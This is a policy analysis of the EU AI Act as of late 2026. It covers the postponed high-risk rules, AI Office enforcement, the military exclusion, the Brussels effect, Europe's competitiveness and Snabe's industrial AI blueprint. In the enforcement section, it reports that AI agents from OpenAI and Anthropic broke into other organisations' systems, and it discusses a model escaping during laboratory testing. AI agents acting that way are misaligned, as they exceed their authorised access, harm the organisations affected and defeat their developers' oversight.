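The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, policing, border control and running power grids. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, document their data and let people oversee the system. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

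The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place, so the postponement did little to relax the rules on frontier developers, although people often describe it as a retreat from the whole Act. The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

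### Enforcement by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Mondaq reports that one set, sent to developers of advanced models, covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies also received questions, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

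In October the Office began looking into the incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. It sent both companies more questions on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

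By early December, the Commission had not publicly announced a fine or a finding that any developer of a general-purpose model had broken the Act. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), urged the Commission to do more than ask questions if necessary, by running its own evaluations, imposing fines and removing models from the market. The letter also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

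The incidents have raised a legal question about when the EU AI Act begins to apply. Its *Article 2* excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover a model that escapes during a laboratory test. A Commission official replied that the Act does cover such a model if the escape affects the EU market, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports.

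The official's reading makes practical sense but stretches the text. The exclusion protects a developer only if its model had not yet reached the market, regardless of where the model's agents end up. A court may have to settle the matter.

An intelligence explosion would probably begin with models that a company uses only for its own research, and the EU's AI Act may not cover them. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that help judges interpret it, exempts models used purely for internal work in some cases. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but then excludes models used only for research before their release. A developer could therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover its most dangerous work until it puts a model on the market.

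### The military exclusion

Article 2 also excludes AI systems on the market or in use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a government or a private contractor builds or runs them. For example, the Act does not cover software that chooses targets for a French missile.

The Act's exclusion applies only to systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company cannot take a product out of the Act by selling one copy to an army. The exclusion also refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models, so the duties on a model sold to the public still apply if soldiers also use it. The wording is less clear about a general-purpose model built only for an army, but Article 2 separately protects member states' powers over national security.

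Those powers are the main legal reason for the exclusion. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act adds that defence policy has its own legal framework in public international law. EU governments wanted the exclusion, and their 2022 joint negotiating position applied it to both national security and defence, according to Agence Europe.

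The national security exemption could prove narrower than governments hope. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law still applied when governments made telecom companies keep customers' data for security purposes. A post on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal debate, suggests that a future ruling could bring the AI Act into line with such cases. The post also notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. If police use AI to watch a violent demonstration, for example, a government might call it a matter of national security or public security.

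Other law still applies to military AI:

- The laws of war require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm.
- All EU members belong to a 1977 treaty that obliges them to review whether a new weapon would be legal.
- EU export controls cover listed software and technology with both civilian and military uses.
- Each country has its own rules for buying, testing and using weapons.

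These laws govern how armies fight and what companies export. None of them gives the AI Office access to a targeting system.

### One drone, six steps

Suppose a Dutch company builds software that only finds people in drone video, so it is not a general-purpose model. The company sells it to mountain rescuers, then to border guards and an army, and the army eventually passes its own version on to others.

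| Step | Does the AI Act apply? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests the software in its laboratory | No | Other EU law, such as data protection, applies |
| Mountain rescuers buy it to find lost hikers | Yes | Few duties, as this use is probably not high-risk |
| Border guards buy it to detect people crossing | Yes | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| An army uses the same software for scouting | Not to the army's use | The company keeps its duties for civilian sales |
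| The army retrains it to select targets | No | The laws of war and weapons reviews apply |
| The army gives that version to border guards | Yes | The border guards must make sure it complies |

In the fourth step, the army's use of the software falls outside the Act. Under the recital, a system sold for civilian purposes is excluded when someone uses it for military ones, whether or not they modify it. Because the exclusion depends on how the software is used, identical copies can be under different rules on the same day.

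The last step brings the system under the Act. According to the recital, even temporary use of a military system for policing or humanitarian work has this effect. Whoever uses it this way must then make it comply, which may be difficult. The border guards would need to know what data the army used to retrain the software, but that data might include secret footage from a war. The guards could instead ask the company to adapt the original civilian version.

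If the border guards received the military version in 2026, the Act's high-risk duties would not yet apply. Its bans on certain practices would already apply, but none of them forbids simply finding people in drone video.

If the company instead sold one product for both military and civilian use, that product would have to meet the civilian rules. The army could still use it as it liked, and the company could sell the army a separate version without the features those rules require.

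### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Countries that ratify it must ensure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it on the first day. Countries outside Europe can join, so the treaty could in principle cover more countries than the AI Act.

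But the convention leaves out national defence completely, including military targeting systems, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 puts defence outside its work. It is slightly stricter on national security. Countries do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, such as an intelligence agency's use of AI, but those activities must still meet existing obligations under international law, including human rights obligations.

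### Parliament and autonomous weapons

The European Parliament wants to go further, and in 2018 it called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack people without meaningful human control. Clapp (2025) writes in *Defence and artificial intelligence* that the Parliament still wants this ban but also sees AI as strategically important for defence. The Parliament's resolutions do not bind the member states, which command their own armies and represent themselves in the UN's unfinished talks on these weapons.

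Parliament has more influence over EU money. The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research, and the 2021 law that created it bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control over the choice of targets. The law allows grants for defences against such weapons. The ban is binding, but a member state can build the same weapons with its own budget.

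The EU also has no institution with the authority to track the fund's AI systems after their projects end, according to Besliu (2026) in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*.

### Is the exclusion a mistake?

Critics think the exclusion leaves dangerous AI without proper oversight. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that if regulators check a military system only when it enters civilian life, they are too late to fully examine how its makers collected the data and trained the system. The drone's last step supports his argument. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that procurement, certification and operational standards for military AI are already mandatory in practice.

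Both views can be right. Armies have strong reasons to test their weapons, since a drone that misidentifies people can kill their own soldiers. But those tests are mostly secret, differ between countries and may pay little attention to harms that matter in civilian life. They also lack common oversight that outsiders can trust.

Defenders of the exclusion have a good case for keeping weapons out of the AI Act itself. The Act is largely a product safety law, and the officials who enforce it have no special knowledge of whether an attack is lawful. An army at war may also need to change its drones' software within days of the enemy finding a new way to jam them, and people could die while it waits for a civilian assessment.

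This justifies separate rules for military AI, but it doesn't justify having no common rules. Csernatoni accepts that governments have a sovereign right to protect their defence secrets, but argues that the effects of military AI cross borders and that the European Defence Fund shows EU countries can cooperate on defence. She proposes an EU framework for military and dual-use AI that uses the AI Act's risk levels. Member states would have to agree to it, and unless Russia and China joined, it would restrain only one side of a possible war. It could still reduce accidents between European forces and make it safer to pass military systems to civilian agencies.

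Other critics think the Act burdens defence despite the exclusion. Greene (2024) argues in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* that much military AI begins as a commercial product, and that small companies will find compliance harder than large ones. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* warns that civilian rules could change which tools armies can buy, raise costs, and lead to court rulings that affect military work.

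Suppose compliance costs the drone company €300,000. That is 15% of its annual sales if it sells €2 million worth of software, but 0.03% for a company that sells €1 billion worth. The drone company might give up its border customers and then have less money to develop the version the army wants. If it sold only to armies, it would avoid the Act's costs but lose its civilian income.

Greene wrote before the Act took effect and acknowledged that its influence on companies was still unclear. The high-risk duties that would cost the drone company most have not started, so there is little direct evidence of how much they will burden defence firms. The duties on general-purpose models already apply, but mainly to the companies that build the models, not to a small firm that uses one in a drone.

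## Do Europe's rules slow the race, weaken Europe, or neither?

The AI Act could restrain American and Chinese developers, or it could mostly hold back European ones. It could also matter little, because the people who decide how fast frontier AI advances mostly work in the United States and China. A lot depends on how companies respond to European rules that restrict them.

### How a European rule spreads

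In 2022 the EU passed a law requiring new phones sold there to charge through a USB-C socket. From 2023 Apple put the socket into its new iPhones everywhere rather than design a separate iPhone for Europe, presumably because two designs would have cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread beyond Europe because firms or governments elsewhere adopt them.

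Bradford gives five conditions for companies to do this:

- Europe's market is too large to give up.
- Regulators have the skill and the powers to enforce the rule.
- The rule is stricter than those elsewhere.
- Companies cannot escape it by moving, for example because it applies wherever the customer lives.
- A separate European version would cost more than one version for everyone.

*The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) links the EU's outsize influence on technology to the size of its market and to its early rules. The cost of building a separate version of an AI system for Europe is less clear, because it depends on what the rule requires.

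Suppose a developer can either spend €50 million on safety tests for its one model or spend €500 million training a separate model for Europe. It will test the one model, and customers everywhere will get a safer product. Now suppose the tests also take two months, and each month of delay costs the company €100 million in Europe and €900 million elsewhere. Delaying the release everywhere would cost €2 billion, while delaying it only in Europe would cost €200 million, so the company will release the model elsewhere first.

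The Brussels effect is therefore good at spreading precautions that a company takes once, such as a test or better protection for a model's weights, but bad at spreading the delays needed to slow a race.

Even this pressure doesn't apply to models used only inside the developer's laboratory, or built only for the Pentagon or the Chinese military, because the developer has no European sales of them to lose by ignoring EU rules. Those are the models most likely to matter in an intelligence explosion or a war.

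### What companies changed and what they held back

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service a month later, after adding an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. During those weeks it also gave all users a setting to keep their chats out of training. OpenAI said this setting did not result from the Italian order, so it is at best a doubtful example of the Brussels effect. The other changes stayed in Europe because companies can easily vary software by country, unlike a phone's charging port.

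The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have a similarly mixed record. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Signatories must have a written framework for managing severe risks, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had one. The code might make these frameworks harder to abandon, though in February 2026 Anthropic still dropped its pledge to pause.

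Companies have also kept products out of Europe:

- Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU nearly four months after the United States and Britain in 2023.
- Apple's AI features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.
- Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold its Llama models that handle images from the EU, and its licence then barred European companies from using them.

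These disputes were about privacy and competition law rather than the AI Act. In each case, the company kept developing its AI at the same speed. When the Brussels effect fails, European rules delay Europeans' access to AI without slowing the race.

Foreign governments have not copied Europe's rules for AI models much either, as Schwab and colleagues found when they compared 20 jurisdictions. California passed a law in 2025 that makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It resembles the European code, but Californian lawmakers could also draw on their own expert report. Because most leading American developers are based in California, its law may reach them more directly than Europe's does.

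European rules could still make the race a little safer without slowing it. If every company that sells in Europe has to run the same tests, none falls behind the others by testing. The Act also required OpenAI and Anthropic to tell European officials about their agents' break-ins. But the rules give the EU less power over Chinese developers, many of which publish open models that people can download even if the company sells nothing in Europe.

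### What the rules cost Europe

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect, so researchers can only measure the effects of older laws. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that two years after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less computing. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that the law drove about a third of apps off Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. These effects are large, but a privacy law is partly meant to reduce how much data companies collect.

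There are only forecasts of the AI Act's costs. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4%. Independent verification would add several thousand euros. A company without a quality management system could pay far more to set one up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated a total cost to the European economy of €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures replied that the think tank had applied the highest costs to too many companies. All these estimates predate the rules on general-purpose models.

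Even the critics' figure for compliance costs is only about €6 billion a year. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, estimated in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that the EU needs an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment every year. Rules can also do harm beyond compliance costs, for example if investors avoid a start-up because it is unclear which duties will apply. Draghi counted regulation among Europe's problems, and more than half of small European companies name it as one of their biggest. But other causes of the lag look much larger.

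### Money, electricity and chips

The EU attracted only 5–6% of global private investment in AI the previous year and has less than 5% of global computing capacity, according to figures relayed in Key4biz's *AI industriale, presentato il piano di Snabe per l’Europa*. The same plan attributes 59 of the most advanced models to the United States, 35 to China and two to Europe, according to Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*.

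The AI Act can't have caused most of this gap, because its rules for AI models took effect only in August 2025 and Europe was already far behind in 2024. The European total of two models also includes Britain, which left the EU before the Act existed. Britain kept the EU's privacy law, however, so other European rules may still have contributed to the gap. But Britain's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, joined Google in 2014, before either law existed, partly because Google could pay for far more computing than DeepMind could.

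Many European companies have likewise moved abroad for funding. Draghi's report found that 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 reached a value of a billion dollars, and that 40 of them had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. When Europeans cannot finance large, risky investments, outsiders often do, according to a note prepared for EU leaders in November 2026 and reported in InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). Talent is less scarce than money. Mistral's founders, for example, had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta before starting the company.

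Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, blames high energy costs and a lack of capital, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană vrea să desemneze un „emisar pentru AI*. Draghi found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A data centre with 100,000 chips, drawing 140 megawatts, uses about 1.2 million megawatt-hours a year. If each megawatt-hour costs €60 more in Europe, the extra bill is about €74 million a year, which is not decisive if the chips cost €3 billion. Delays in getting electricity may do more damage than its price. The think tank Ember reported in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's main hubs wait seven to ten years on average for a grid connection, and the race may be over by then.

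Europe makes the machines that print advanced chips but few of the chips. In 2023 it set a goal of producing 20% of the world's chips by 2030. Two years later the EU's auditors expected it to reach 11.7%.

Csernatoni thinks the real obstacles are underfunding, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure, and that loosening the rules would not remove them. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries act like a tariff of about 44% on goods and 110% on services. Those figures probably overstate the barriers, because they also reflect people's preference for local products. Some of the barriers are rules set by national governments rather than the EU. A maker of driverless vehicles may have to satisfy up to 27 governments, and one European rule could cost it less than 27 national ones.

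Regulation is therefore a poor explanation of why Europe has so few frontier models. For frontier AI, the view that the rules matter little is closest to the truth. That view is less accurate for a small company making medical software or an app, because its costs depend much more on the law than on how many gigawatts of capacity Europe can build.

### Would fewer rules make anyone safer?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the idea that a country can gain security by removing safety rules to dominate AI, a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that deregulation gives a country a lead of only months, because rivals soon catch up. It may not speed up innovation either, since investors may prefer clear rules to uncertainty about who is liable for accidents. He also argues that it makes the country less secure, because weaker safeguards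 give adversaries better propaganda tools, help more people make biological weapons and, in the long run, make uncontrollable AI more likely. If every country deregulates for fear of the others, all of them face these dangers and none stays ahead.

Abiri argues that leads disappear quickly, citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The figures appear to be differences in scores on Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and percentages of those scores mean very little. Chinese models did nearly catch up on Arena, so his point still holds. It will not persuade someone who expects an intelligence explosion, because a lead of months might then be decisive.

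Abiri's argument is stronger for Europe than for the United States. Removing safety rules might at least extend an American lead, but the EU has no lead, and repealing the AI Act would not supply the chips or money it lacks. Repeal would also end the EU's legal right to question the companies that build frontier AI, a right few other governments have. But the argument does not show that every European rule is worth keeping, since duplicate paperwork that protects nobody makes Europe poorer.

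### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

On 13 November 2026 the leaders of the 27 EU countries held their first summit on AI. The informal format was meant for open discussion, according to the Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*. Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said afterwards that the leaders had not come to take decisions, according to Calea Europeană's *Nicușor Dan, după primul summit în care liderii UE au discutat*. He said the difficulty was regulating for safety without delaying Europe in a very intense economic competition.

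The leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, on competitiveness, and from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and warned of the dangers of AI. The preparatory note listed Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers for computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and AI software. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said Europe needed much more funding and looked to the EU's next long-term budget for a large part of it. He also argued that the EU's experience with the AI Act meant it could help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, InfoCom reports.

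Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, put the investment needed for "tech sovereignty" at €500 billion or more. She said the EU was mobilising about €30 billion for seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The €30 billion is roughly an eighth of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. EU leaders will discuss the subject again on 5 February 2027.

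### The envoy's blueprint

Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, delivered his first recommendations on 30 November. He said Europe has "roughly 12-18 months" to speed up if it wants to lead in the responsible use of industrial AI, according to The Straits Times' *EU envoy sounds alarm on Europe’s AI lag*. Industrial AI means AI in factories, hospitals, farms and machines. Snabe thinks Europe has an advantage in this field because of its engineers and its private industrial data, which a chatbot company cannot collect from the internet.

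His blueprint contains ten initiatives. Six cover health, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. The other four cover AI models, governance, energy and computing, and chips, and include a European centre for chip design. He wants simpler rules, faster certification of AI models, more data sharing, and public money where private investors see too much risk.

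The most precise target is to raise Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from under 5% to 15% by 2030. This is much harder when the total is growing. If the world's capacity doubled every year for four years, it would grow 16-fold, and Europe would need at least 48 times its present capacity to reach 15%.

The blueprint is only advice. A public consultation runs until 22 January 2027, and Snabe's full report is due in March, when the Commission will review progress. Snabe also chairs Siemens, a large industrial company that would benefit from simpler rules and more industrial AI. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into his appointment after complaints from campaign groups, and he suspended several other roles, including a seat on a Google Cloud advisory board, according to Mediafax's *Europa poate învinge SUA și China în cursa inteligenței artificiale industriale*. The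 Commission says it checked for conflicts of interest but has not published its findings, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*. His interest is a reason to look for independent evidence before accepting his advice on regulation, though it doesn't make the figures on computing wrong.

### Rival strategies

Mensch wants Europe to join the frontier. He told the leaders in Dublin that Europe has all the technology and talent it needs to lead but lacks speed, funding and coordination, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France agreed and asked Europe to give its technology companies their first big contracts. Mistral would be an obvious beneficiary. The scenario *Europe 2031* (June 2026) also makes a case for joining the frontier.

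A third competitor could make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams are fully hostile and know each other's capability, adding a third team raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. This assumes that the newcomer is as likely to lead as the others. But a European project with a twentieth of the world's computing power would hardly alarm the United States or China, so it might cost a great deal while adding little danger or influence.

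In September Snabe told the commissioners to worry less about winning the race to develop AI and more about using it, according to a Politico report relayed by 24часа. Von der Leyen has likewise said Europe should aim to benefit most from frontier models. By her figures, 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, against 66% in Finland, so there is plenty of room for wider use. Focusing on use costs less than a frontier project and suits Europe's strengths, but it leaves European factories dependent on foreign models for any job that a specialised European model can't do.

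For that reason, others, including *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, put secure access and resilience first. Von der Leyen warned on 30 November that dependence on foreign models would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. The US withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June had shown that access could end quickly. China has also proposed controls on exporting the technology for training models. Before the Dublin summit, the US secretary of state told diplomats to play down talk of an American "kill switch", according to Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year*.

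Snabe's blueprint partly adopts this position. Under it, Europe would make only enough itself to keep a choice of suppliers. But if American companies owned most of the new data centres, Europe could reach its 15% target and still need Washington's goodwill.

Europe could also try to be a rule-maker and broker. Costa's remarks in Dublin suggest such a role, and Csernatoni argued in 2024 that the EU should help build a coalition of countries to govern military AI. During the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators met in Helsinki and Vienna for their first talks on limiting long-range missiles, but the host countries did not decide the terms of the treaties. Washington and Beijing have already begun a dialogue on AI without Europe, so a European broker would need to offer something they lack.

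Europe could, for example, become a trusted tester of AI models. American and Chinese companies both want European customers, so European inspectors might be able to examine both countries' models by the same methods and publish comparable results. The AI Office's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff in August, would first have to grow a great deal. Csernatoni warns that if the EU loosens its rules without building its own AI, it could lose both its influence over standards and its technological independence. Loosening the rules in this way would hurt the broker strategy most, because that strategy depends on rules that others take seriously.

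### European armies

Snabe's plan extends beyond factories and farms to defence. Hohmann (2026), a newsletter writer hostile to the plan, quotes its goal of making European armed forces "AI native" by 2030 and its call for investment in "AI-enabled combat systems", command and control, and autonomous drones.

According to an Arabic report by SANA, Syria's state news agency, the blueprint proposes computing capacity reserved for defence and space, and existing European data centres could house some of it. The aim is to have 35% of the required capacity running by early 2029. European governments would also share military databases and train their systems on data from the war in Ukraine. Some of that training could happen without the original data leaving Ukraine, which would protect the country's military secrets.

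European governments have started to seek this data. Germany and Norway have signed agreements to study Delta, Ukraine's system for combining drone video with other battlefield information, and Britain plans to train military AI on Ukrainian data, according to The Straits Times' *Europe ‘seriously lagging’ on military AI* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, who helped develop Delta and was Ukraine's defence minister until July, says Europe is "seriously lagging behind", though he is setting up a defence company and may profit if Europeans believe him.

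These plans compete mainly with Russia. They have a military purpose and respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine, so they look like one side of an arms race, with Russia's own programmes as the other. They also create a security dilemma, since Moscow cannot tell from a drone factory whether the drones will defend Estonia or attack Russian bases. Systems that can only shoot down other drones are easier to present as defensive, but they are late. According to a leaked report described in Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026), only a third of the EU's counter-drone programmes will deliver by 2030.

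A balancer adds its weight to the weaker side so that neither can dominate. Europe could do this between the United States and China only if its forces worked without permission from either, which they do not today. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, argues that European allies need to be able to use advanced AI in defence without the United States. According to SANA, the same think tank found that the security and defence bodies of 23 European countries depend on American cloud services. European armies also rely heavily on the United States, through NATO, for the systems that direct troops in battle. In 2025 the Commission drafted plans to speed up European alternatives that use AI, according to Mediafax's *UE promovează o nouă strategie în domeniul AI*.

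Even if Europe succeeded completely, it would still be far from able to balance a country that had superintelligence. Software that spots tanks or jamming needs far less computing than a frontier model, so Europe can afford it. This software could make an attack on Europe much less likely to succeed, but it would give European leaders little say over what happens in American or Chinese laboratories.

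European rearmament could also affect the rivalry between the United States and China. If European armies needed less American help against Russia, the United States could move ships, aircraft and air defences to Asia. That might deter China from attacking Taiwan, or it might persuade Chinese leaders to attack before the reinforcements arrive.
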